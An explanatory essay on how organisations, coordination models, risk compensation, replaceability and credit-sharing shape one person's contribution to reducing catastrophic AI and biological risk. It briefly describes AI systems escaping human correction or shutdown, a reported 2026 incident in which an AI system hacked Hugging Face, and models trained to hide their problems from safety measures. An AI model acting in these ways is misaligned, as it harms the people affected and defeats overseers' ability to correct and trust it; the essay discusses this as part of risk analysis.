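# How organisations shape what one person can do to reduce catastrophic technological risk

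## What does it mean for one person to reduce a catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology causes death or damage on a global scale, up to human extinction. Nuclear war is the oldest example. A false alarm could lead one nuclear-armed state to launch its missiles, and its rival would launch in return. In biology the main worry is a pandemic from a pathogen engineered to be deadlier or more contagious than natural ones. With AI the usual example is loss of control, in which highly capable systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Nearly everyone who tries to lower these risks for a living works inside an organisation, and what each person adds depends on their colleagues, employer and funder.

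Nobody can measure how large the risks are, because there are no past human extinctions to count. The available estimates are judgements, and they differ widely. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports estimates from just over 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 for the chance that a biological catastrophe causes human extinction within a century. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

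One person's effect on such a risk is even harder to see, because a catastrophe that never happens might not have happened without that person's work either. We can at least be exact about what "effect" means. The word has three common meanings, which can give very different answers about the same person.

### Marginal, average and counterfactual impact

Suppose an agency has nine inspectors who visit laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Together they find 81 serious faults a year. When a tenth inspector joins, the total rises to 85.

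Average impact is the total effect of a group divided by the number of people in it, which here is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5 faults each. Marginal impact is the change in the outcome from adding one more person (or one more unit of money), which here is 85 minus 81, or 4 faults. The tenth inspector may be as good as the others but adds less because the first nine had already gone to the worst laboratories. In symbols, if $V(n)$ is what $n$ people achieve together, the average impact is $V(n)/n$ and the marginal impact of the last person to join is $V(n) - V(n-1)$.

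Marginal impact can also be higher than average impact. Suppose the law requires two inspectors at every visit, and each pair finds 17 faults a year. Nine inspectors make four pairs, with one left over, and find 68 faults. A tenth completes a fifth pair and brings the total to 85. The average is still 8.5 faults per inspector, but the tenth inspector now adds 17 to the total instead of 4. So a newcomer can infer very little from a high average about what joining would achieve.

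Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or group. If the tenth inspector in the first version of the agency had turned the job down, a runner-up might have taken it and found 3 of the 4 extra faults. In that case, the post still has a marginal impact of 4, but the person who filled it has a counterfactual impact of 1. A full calculation would also include what the runner-up did in another job. Similarly, if the laboratories would have found 30 of the 85 faults without the agency, the agency's counterfactual impact is 55.

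Finding a fault lowers the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that the fault might have led to an outbreak nobody could contain. Finding four more faults a year might cut the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, or not at all. Most people who work on catastrophic risks can count their inspections, papers or laws, but have to guess how much these reduce the risk.

### The kinds of organisation

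The inspector can do nothing without an agency that has a right of entry. Other work on catastrophic risk also depends on its setting, and each of the main settings offers something the others don't.

- A university institute, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, can award degrees and give a researcher years to spend on a question that no customer or minister has asked.
- An independent nonprofit can test the models of several rival companies and publish the results while belonging to none of them. METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities, work like this.
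- An AI company can change the model itself. Its staff design the training and see the model before anyone outside does. This matters most at the frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models of their time.
- A government body can make a safeguard compulsory. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft US bill from June 2026 under which a federal centre would license outside auditors, and frontier companies would have to retain one for regular audits.
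- A campaign group can back or oppose candidates for office, which US charities may not do. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported less than three weeks before the US midterm elections that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major funding force.
- A funder can bring any of the other kinds into being, or let one close, by deciding where the money goes.

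The same person, with the same skills, could therefore have quite different effects in different institutional positions. A person's "institutional position" is the organisation they belong to, their role in it, and the access and authority they have.

### How many people there are

How much one more person adds also depends on how many people already work on the problem. AI safety is the field where people have tried most often to count them. One estimate put the field at about 400 people in 2022, with 300 doing technical research on AI systems and 100 doing other work such as policy and advocacy. Hilton (2023) gave the same total in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, but with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, so these numbers are rough.

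An updated count in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time equivalents working on AI safety, with two half-time jobs counting as one full-time equivalent. The method was to list every organisation known to work on AI safety, then use each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications to make an informed guess at how many people did this work full time. After corrections, the list held 67 active technical organisations with 604 people and 49 non-technical ones with 500.

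Several people in the field thought the figure too low, with good reason. It counts only staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out university researchers who work on the subject full-time in departments with other names. It also omits most Chinese institutes. Even the listed organisations may have more people than the figure includes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 technical staff, but a member of the centre put the number nearer 18. Other errors make the figure too high. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, though someone who works there thought only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the most advanced AI. On balance, the omissions look larger. They also make growth since 2022 hard to measure, because some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from a longer list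 rather than new people.

80,000 Hours also thinks 1,100 is probably an undercount, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. Even fewer people work full time on preventing the worst engineered pandemics, with rough counts ranging from under 100 to about 160.

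80,000 Hours infers from the small size of the AI field that each additional person can make a bigger difference, which is a claim about marginal impact. This inference holds if the field works like the first version of the inspection agency, where early arrivals take the best opportunities and later ones get what is left. But if people are useful only in combination, as with the paired inspectors, a newcomer to a small field could just as easily have nobody to work with.

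By April 2026 nobody had published a comparable headcount for the new year, but a partial one appeared in March in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Mint column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson. At Olson's request, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The 2025 headcount had about 105 at the same companies, with none at xAI. Much of the gap must be a matter of definition, since Glass.ai included people who protect users' mental health and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Three of the companies said 373 was too low but declined to supply their own figures.

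The other sign of growth is the number of people in training. Organisers of research fellowships in AI safety expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish their programmes in 2026, about twice the entire 2025 headcount. It is unknown how many will find jobs in the field and stay.

### Counting papers instead of people

Papers are easier to count than people, and the figures for papers extend into 2026. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly through conferences. One count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts, and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a similar method on ten conferences, including those three, for 2020 to 2025.

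| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 (0.7% of accepted papers) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | no figure |

The two columns agree closely, though they are not independent, because the conferences overlap and both counts relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety that includes general work on making models robust and explainable. They found 2,874 purely safety papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, even without the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, while Silva found 2,182 with those meetings included. Roytburg and Miller also found 9,634 people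 who had written on safety but not on the neighbouring subject of AI ethics. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more papers, and most of the others presumably did not stay in the field.

The paper counts suggest that the headcounts miss people. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with a retrievable full text had one. So most of the growth is coming from researchers whom a list of safety organisations would leave out.

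The thirtyfold rise in safety papers does not mean that effort to prevent catastrophe rose thirtyfold, since some of the papers may have little to do with it. Silva, whose main complaint is that safety research ignores harm to Black communities, found that three subjects made up 72% of the papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers in six years, or 1.3%, covered AI deception, keeping control of models that might resist it, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk. The three-conference count put the same four subjects at about 4%. These shares may be too low, because much of this research appears in company reports and blog posts and never goes to a conference. Interpretability may also prove very important for preventing loss of control.

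By any of these estimates, far fewer people do this work than have a stake in it. The world has about eight billion people, so 1,100 AI safety workers is about one for every seven million. A global catastrophe would affect nearly everyone, and everyone would benefit from avoiding it, but none of the 1,100 decides alone whether it happens. A researcher may find a flaw in a model, but an engineer has to fix it, a manager has to accept the delay, and a rival company may release a model with the same flaw. Each person has almost no control over the outcome, so whether one person's work can still matter depends on how these small pieces of control combine.

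## How do many people's efforts add up to less risk?

Economists use formulas to describe how individual efforts combine into a joint result. The same day's work can be worth a lot under one formula and nothing under another. Below, $x_i$ is the effort of person or organisation $i$, and $V$ is the protection that everyone gets from all the efforts together.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

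In the simplest case, efforts add up:

$$V = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$$

A newcomer who gives 10 to a vaccine fund adds 10 to it, whatever everyone else has given. But as with the laboratory inspectors, each extra 10 may buy a bit less protection than the one before.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that plenty of shared protection doesn't add up. Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each landowner builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everybody, so

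$$V = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

Raising any dike but the lowest does nothing to prevent a flood. Companies that make DNA to order are in a similar position. If nine of them check their orders for dangerous sequences and the tenth doesn't, a buyer with bad intentions can go to the tenth. Someone who improves the checks at one of the nine does almost nothing to reduce the risk, but might reduce it a lot by working at the tenth.

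Hirshleifer's opposite case is a city with several anti-missile batteries, all firing at one incoming missile. One hit saves the city, and further hits add nothing:

$$V = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

Progress in research can depend mostly on the best result. If fifty groups look for a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, everyone can use the best method that any of them finds, and the other forty-nine matter much less. A newcomer adds something only by beating the best method so far.

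As a rough model, suppose the quality of each attempt is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ attempts then averages $n/(n+1)$. A second attempt raises the expected best from 0.50 to 0.67, while a tenth raises it only from 0.90 to 0.91. The worst of $n$ attempts averages $1/(n+1)$, so where the result depends on the weakest attempt, a tenth attempt lowers the expected result from 0.10 to 0.09. For example, an extra company that can make dangerous DNA increases the risk even if it is as careful as the others on average.

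### Free riding

So far we have taken each party's effort as given. In practice, each party decides how much effort to make and pays for it, while everyone shares the benefit. Hal Varian, another economist, worked out the consequences in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). In his model, party $i$ gains $v_i$ if a shared system works and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort. More effort makes the system more likely to work, but each extra unit helps less than the one before.

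Suppose two companies depend on the same system, and its protection depends on the sum of their efforts. Alone, Company A would pay for 100 units of effort because it has more to lose, while Company B would pay for only 60. Once A has supplied 100, another unit would cost B more than B would gain, so B free rides, contributing nothing but still enjoying the protection. The total is also too low, because A stops when another unit isn't worth the cost to A, ignoring the benefit to B.

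Now an outside charity supplies 20 units. Company A still wants 100 in total, so it cuts its own effort to 80. The charity has saved A some money, but the system is exactly as reliable as before. This is called crowding out. One party's effort leads others to do less of the same thing, so the total rises by less than that party added or, as here, not at all.

In the weakest-link case, the party that cares least sets the level. B won't go above 60, and A gains nothing by going further alone, so A stops at 60 too. Outside help works much better in this case. If the charity pays enough of B's costs that B will go to 80, A has a reason to follow, so the charity's money increases A's effort instead of reducing it. In the best-shot case, one party pays for the shot while the rest wait, and there is also a danger that everyone waits for somebody else.

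### Parts that work some of the time

Most real safeguards are neither a dike of known height nor a certain hit. They work with some probability. The economist Michael Kremer studied production in which every part has to work, in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The O-rings were seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after one of them failed in cold weather. If part $i$ works with probability $q_i$, and the parts fail independently of each other, then

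$$P(\text{success}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

In a layered defence, catastrophe happens only if every layer fails. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), use three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover even if it does. If $c$ is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, $g$ the chance that it then gets past response, and $e$ the chance that it then gets past resilience, the chance of extinction is

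$$p = c \times g \times e$$

These two formulas add chance to two of Hirshleifer's. O-ring production corresponds to his weakest link, since one failure is enough to ruin the result, and a layered defence corresponds to his best shot, since only one layer has to work.

The benefit of raising one part's chance of working from 0.5 to 0.6 depends on the other parts and on the formula used to combine them.

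| | Each of the other two parts works half the time | Each of the other two parts works nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer defence: chance of catastrophe | falls from 12.5% to 10% (2.5 points) | falls from 0.5% to 0.4% (0.1 point) |
| All three parts must work: chance of success | rises from 12.5% to 15% (2.5 points) | rises from 40.5% to 48.6% (8.1 points) |

In the layered defence, the improvement is worth 25 times as much when the other layers are poor, because good layers would have caught most of the failures anyway. In O-ring production, where every part must work, the same improvement is worth over three times as much when the other parts are good, because poor ones would often have ruined the result anyway. So a person has a reason to join the weakest effort in a layered defence but the strongest in O-ring production. Kremer used the O-ring formula to explain why highly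 skilled workers tend to work together.

Both formulas can apply to the same job. A team building an early-warning system for new pathogens needs the sampling, sequencing and reporting all to work, but the finished system is only one of several layers of defence. On this reasoning, a person should look for a strong team in an area with weak defences, though that combination is harder to find than either alone.

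Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend working on the layer whose failure rate can be halved most cheaply, because halving $c$, $g$ or $e$ always halves $p$. A failure rate near 100% may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for instance, almost nothing could stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies rather than on the middle layer. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large enough budget should go to all three, because the cheap improvements in any one of them run out.

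Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that this arithmetic leaves out interactions between the layers. A single event can weaken several layers at once. They give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on an airport runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes to this one, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing planes off the runway.

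Such common causes can account for most of the total risk. Suppose three layers each fail independently one time in ten, which gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If there is also a 1% chance of a war that disables all three, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 1.1%. Making one layer perfect in peacetime would then remove only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, while halving the chance of war would remove about 0.5. A diplomat who helps prevent war could therefore reduce the risk of a pandemic more than a specialist in any one layer, even without ever thinking about pandemics.

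### When safety makes people bolder

Varian's free riders cut back on safety when someone else supplies it. People can also respond to added safety by keeping their own safety measures but taking more risk. In the standard example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell 2024) applies the idea to AI with a small mathematical model.

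The effect of outsiders' safety work depends on whether it comes before or after an AI company decides how capable a system to deploy. If the company decides first, more safety work improves the chance of survival. But if the outsiders go first, the company can respond by doing less safety work itself, which is crowding out, or by deploying a more capable system, which is risk compensation. To isolate risk compensation, Trammell assumes that the company does no safety work of its own.

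Let $S$ be the amount of outside safety work and $C$ the capability that the company chooses. In the basic version of the model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$ (here $e$ is the constant 2.718, not the resilience term above). It is 100% when $C$ is zero, falls as capability rises and rises with safety work. If all goes well, the company gets a benefit of $C + k$. If there is a catastrophe, it gets zero. The number $k$ is therefore how much better the people at the company consider life without the new AI than a catastrophe. The company chooses $C$ to maximise its expected benefit:

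$$(C + k)\,e^{-C/S}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $C = S - k$, or no deployment if $S$ is no bigger than $k$. If the company deploys, the chance of survival is $e^{-(1 - k/S)}$. When $k$ is zero, $S$ drops out, so the chance is 37% however much safety work anyone does.

| Outside safety work ($S$) | Survival if $k = 1$ | Survival if $k = 0$ | Survival if $k = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% | 14% |
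| 2 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 47% | 37% | 29% |

Safety work backfires when $k$ is positive, that is, when the people at the company would rather have no AI than a catastrophe. This is surely the normal case. These sensible preferences lead to a bad result because a company with something to lose holds back while the technology is very dangerous, and safety work removes its reason to hold back. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer people would die in crashes.

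Aeroplanes did eventually become very safe, because there is a limit to what anyone gains by flying recklessly. Trammell adds a similar limit to the model, a level of capability beyond which the company has nothing to gain. With $k = 1$ and a limit of 3, survival falls to 47% at $S = 4$ as before, but then rises to 61% at $S = 6$ and 69% at $S = 8$, because the company no longer gains by trading the extra safety for more capability. So full compensation requires both a positive $k$ and safety worries that keep the company's capability well below the level it would otherwise choose.

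In the discussion under *Notes on risk compensation*, one reader replied that AI companies weren't meaningfully holding back, so safety work had little restraint to loosen. Trammell largely agreed that this was true in 2024, but expected restraint to grow as systems began to offer enormous benefits alongside large risks. Some restraint has appeared since. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) reports that Anthropic is holding back general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests) improve. Anyone who improves the classifiers therefore also brings the release forward. The work might still be worthwhile, but an estimate of what the classifiers achieve should include the effects of the earlier release.

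The same reader raised what I think is a better objection, that much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous systems are, as well as making them safer. A test that reveals a dangerous ability may make a company more careful, and it can narrow the differences of opinion that lead the most optimistic company to press ahead. Trammell accepts that the model's logic does not apply to such tests or to legal limits on capability.

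Measured safety improvements usually do help, and many of the studies that followed Peltzman's found little or no compensation. Trammell answers that drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer, so short studies would miss part of the effect. Nobody in the discussion could point to an estimate for AI. The model shows that complete compensation is possible among rational people, which many would have doubted, but it doesn't show how common this is.

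### Work that companies would have paid for anyway

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, applies the argument more directly to particular jobs. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models behave, because misbehaviour damages the brand and invites lawsuits and regulation. A company will therefore fund safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. A company would, for example, pay to train its models to refuse harmful requests anyway. If a charity does that work, the company spends less on safety and keeps the difference, as Company A did.

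The post also argues that visible accidents serve as warnings. They make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety spending and stricter rules, so safety work that prevents the accidents also prevents this response. The author thinks an accident prompted such a response on a large scale in 2026, when an AI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In the author's view, OpenAI had let its safety effort lag behind its models' abilities before the incident, which then gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. On this account, a charity that had paid for enough safety work to prevent the incident would also have prevented the investment.

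The author even suggests that, while AI systems are still too weak to take over, preventing small accidents could do slight harm if larger ones would have led to a treaty. This argument no longer applies once systems are strong enough to take over, and nobody knows when that will be. A failure after that point might be the catastrophe itself, with nobody left in a position to learn from it.

The post contains several replies to its own case:

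- Companies may settle for safety that looks good on simple measures, and could train models that hide their problems. It matters whether the people doing the work care about catastrophe or only about the measure.
- Some companies may pay for safety beyond what is profitable. If such a company would spend its savings well, saving it money is a benefit.
- Some work has no commercial buyer and prevents few visible accidents. The author's examples are ambitious new approaches to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and methods for verifying that countries are keeping to a treaty.

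Crowding out is also limited because a company can't cut its safety spending below zero, so outside work can displace only as much as the company would have done. Safety staff are a small share of employees at the four companies in the Mint column, which leaves little to displace compared with what safety might eventually need. Crowding out happens only if outsiders do the same work as the company. If they find a method that halves the cost of making a model safe, the next dollar the company spends on safety buys twice as much, and the company might well spend more. The crowding-out argument looks strong against a charity that duplicates the company's product work for next quarter, but it is much weaker against basic research.

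Safety research can also do harm by affecting companies unequally. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that cautious companies adopt outside safety standards more readily than reckless ones, so the extra tests slow the cautious companies down and the reckless ones get ahead. This is another weakest-link problem, because the new standard improves safety mainly at companies that were already cautious. As the title suggests, the remedy is far more advocacy, aimed at rules that bind the reckless companies too. Which kind of employer a safety researcher should choose depends partly on these offsets.

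### The unilateralist's curse

Everyone in the models so far either reduces risk or takes it knowingly. People can also cause a catastrophe by mistake while trying to do good, and the more such people there are, the more likely this becomes. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think it is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

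All of the scientists meant well, and most of them judged correctly. But the decision fell to whoever was most optimistic, because any one of them could act alone. If each of $n$ people has a chance $m$ of wrongly judging a harmful act to be a good one, and they judge independently, the chance that somebody does it is

$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

If $m$ is 5%, one person has a 5% chance of doing the harmful thing. The chance that at least one person does it is 23% among five people and 64% among twenty. A large field therefore needs much better judgement than a small one to be equally safe. If each of the 1,100 AI safety workers in the 2025 headcount could release some dangerous finding, and each had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that somebody would release it is about two in three.

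Real people's errors are less independent than this. The scientists have read the same papers and talk to each other, so they will often be right or wrong together, and the true chance will be lower than the formula gives. Copying each other does harm if the shared opinion is mistaken.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act more as the group would and less on their own judgement. They can discuss the decision first, put it to a vote, or leave it to someone with authority over all of them. Someone who can't consult the others can still treat their inaction as evidence against acting, since they probably had the same opportunity and chose not to take it.

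A whistleblower also does alone what colleagues have decided against, so a good act can look just like a harmful one to the person doing it. If everyone strictly deferred to their colleagues, true warnings would stay secret along with dangerous recipes. I would give most weight to whether the act can be undone. A scientist who waits a month can still publish, but can't take the information back once it is out. The case for deferring to colleagues is therefore strongest when the act would release dangerous information, and much weaker when it would raise an alarm with people who can check it. A single funder can also override the others' judgment, since a harmful project that nine funders reject needs only a tenth to accept it.

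### Anthropic's six-week delay

One company can also train a more dangerous AI model while the others refrain. In November 2026 Anthropic did briefly refrain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. The plan included moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

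Anthropic's six-week delay in training postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), who put the delay into the model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic kept doing research during the delay. Amodei acknowledged that this smaller-scale research would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). When the larger training run begins, it can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime.

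Other forms of delay do better in the same model. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effects accumulate because the wait applies to each new model, but they are still modest, since researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

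Rivals set a further limit. If $T_i$ is the date on which company $i$ would first build a dangerous system, the world first faces one on

$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$$

This is another weakest-link problem, because a delay by the leading developer alone cannot gain more time than its lead. Suppose Anthropic would build a dangerous system on day 100 and its closest rival would build one on day 120. If Anthropic's system slips by a full 42 days, the rival's comes first, on day 120, and the world gains 20 days. If the rival would have built one on day 95, the world gains nothing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

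A commenter on StanislavKrym's post considered what this means for a company that believes it is the most careful. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology first, and 60% if someone else does. If the company stops alone, the chance falls by 20 percentage points, unless the extra time or the example it sets makes up the difference. The calculation is reasonable if the two numbers are right, but every company can find reasons to give itself the higher one.

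The dates in the formula aren't fully independent either, which helps the company that slows down. Followers learn from leaders by training on the leaders' outputs and avoiding approaches that the leaders have shown to fail. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this learning. If the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy and slow down somewhat too. Restrictions on all American companies would use up part of their lead, but probably not all of it. A single American company that slows down benefits less, because followers can copy the other leaders.

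A company's practices can also spread to others. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts that it justifies the overall strategy, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which encourages the others to race as well. He also considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. The figure of 2 to 3 days excludes any such influence, good or bad, as well as whatever the reassigned staff achieve, which may matter more than the date. Those staff number over 100, more than a quarter of the 373 people Glass.ai found at four companies in March.

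Rivals could copy the delay more easily if they could see it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, so some delay probably happened. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A law that delayed every company would reduce that disadvantage. In the example above, if Anthropic and its rival are both 42 days late, the first dangerous system arrives on day 142 and the world gains the full 42 days.

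## How much is lost if one member is replaced?

Somebody else can often take the job that one person turns down, just as a rival can build the system that Anthropic delays. A person's replaceability is how much of their work someone else would have done in their place. The tenth laboratory inspector found 4 faults, and the runner-up for the job would have found 3 of them, so the inspector was three-quarters replaceable. The full loss also depends on what happens to the runner-up's other job.

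### The chain of replacements

Suppose three organisations that prepare for pandemics each have one vacancy. Ana is the strongest candidate, followed by Ben and then Carla. If Ana applies, she gets the first post, Ben the second and Carla the third. If she goes into another field, Ben and Carla each move up one and the third post stays empty. The numbers below are in units of useful work per year.

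| Post | If Ana joins | If Ana stays out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ana, 10 | Ben, 8 | 2 |
| Second | Ben, 6 | Carla, 5 | 1 |
| Third | Carla, 3 | nobody, 0 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 6 |

Ana does 10 units of work. Comparing her only with Ben gives a counterfactual impact of 2, but the whole chain gives 6, because her arrival leads to someone filling a third post that would have stayed empty. We then subtract whatever Ana would have achieved in the other field. The total depends heavily on whether the third post would in fact have stayed empty. If Dan would have left a job elsewhere to take that post, and would have done 2 units of work in it, the total drops from 6 to 4, before counting the value of Dan's old job.

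In the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd (2012), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls comparing someone only with the runner-up the "Simple Analysis". It fails because the runner-up also displaces someone, which Todd calls the "Iteration Effect". A "Sophisticated Analysis" therefore has to count every displacement in the chain.

The chain can also lead out of the field. If Ben loses the first post to Ana, he might go to an animal charity because he cares most about animal welfare. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who beats an equally suitable candidate to a job may mostly advance the priorities of the people displaced. This could be good or bad from Ana's point of view. If Ben instead took a job making AI models more capable, Ana's decision to take a post reducing one catastrophic risk could increase another.

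### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Replaceability was one of the main ideas 80,000 Hours presented when it started in 2012. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, many of which another surgeon would otherwise have performed. Sometimes 80,000 Hours went further and suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero.

The argument favoured "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Hardly anyone gives away 30% of their income, so whoever took the job instead almost certainly wouldn't. The philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder, made the academic case in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014), which uses replaceability as one of four arguments for considering a lucrative career over work at a charity.

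A year later came a correction and an apology. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) still accepts the surgeon argument, but only as proof that the true impact is smaller than it looks. It might be half as large, and half of a large benefit is still large. The post gives three reasons why the simple comparison tends to make people look more replaceable than they are:

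- The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and leave the post empty.
- The person who gets the offer is the employer's first choice, and may be much better than the second.
- The runner-up is free to do good work somewhere else, as Ben was.

The second reason depends on how ability varies between candidates. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 applicants beats the second best by only 0.01 on average. If instead a few people are far better than the rest, so that only a quarter as many people reach each doubling of ability, the best applicant averages twice the ability of the second best, however many apply. Employers can't see ability directly, and even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so the gap between the person they hire and the runner-up will be smaller, on average, than the gap between the best and second-best candidates.

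80,000 Hours worried that its early advice had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. It later told readers to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Failing that, they should consider things they could judge more reliably, such as whether the organisation does important work and whether they suit the post. It never dropped the idea of replaceability altogether, and in 2021 it added a pointer to an interview on how to analyse it in practice.

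This seems about right. The surgeon example was a poor guide to small fields, because a country trains many surgeons and has a fairly stable number of surgical posts. In a field of about a thousand people, another good candidate can lead an organisation to create a new post.

### Dividing the credit

Another difficulty with counterfactual impact is that colleagues' individual impacts may not add up to what they achieve together. Suppose two people are both needed for a result worth 100. Losing either one would lose the whole result, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and the two figures add up to 200. If either person could have produced the result alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, though together they produced 100.

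The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the group could have formed. For member $i$ of a group of $n$ people,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[V(\text{earlier arrivals and } i) - V(\text{earlier arrivals})\big]$$

Two people can arrive in two orders. If both are needed, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100. If either is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Each person arrives first in one order and second in the other, so in both cases each adds 50 on average.

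Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) makes the fullest case for using this rule to divide credit in charitable work. The shares always add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, and nobody gains credit by waiting to contribute last. Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently, each get half the credit, whereas a counterfactual calculation gives neither of them any.

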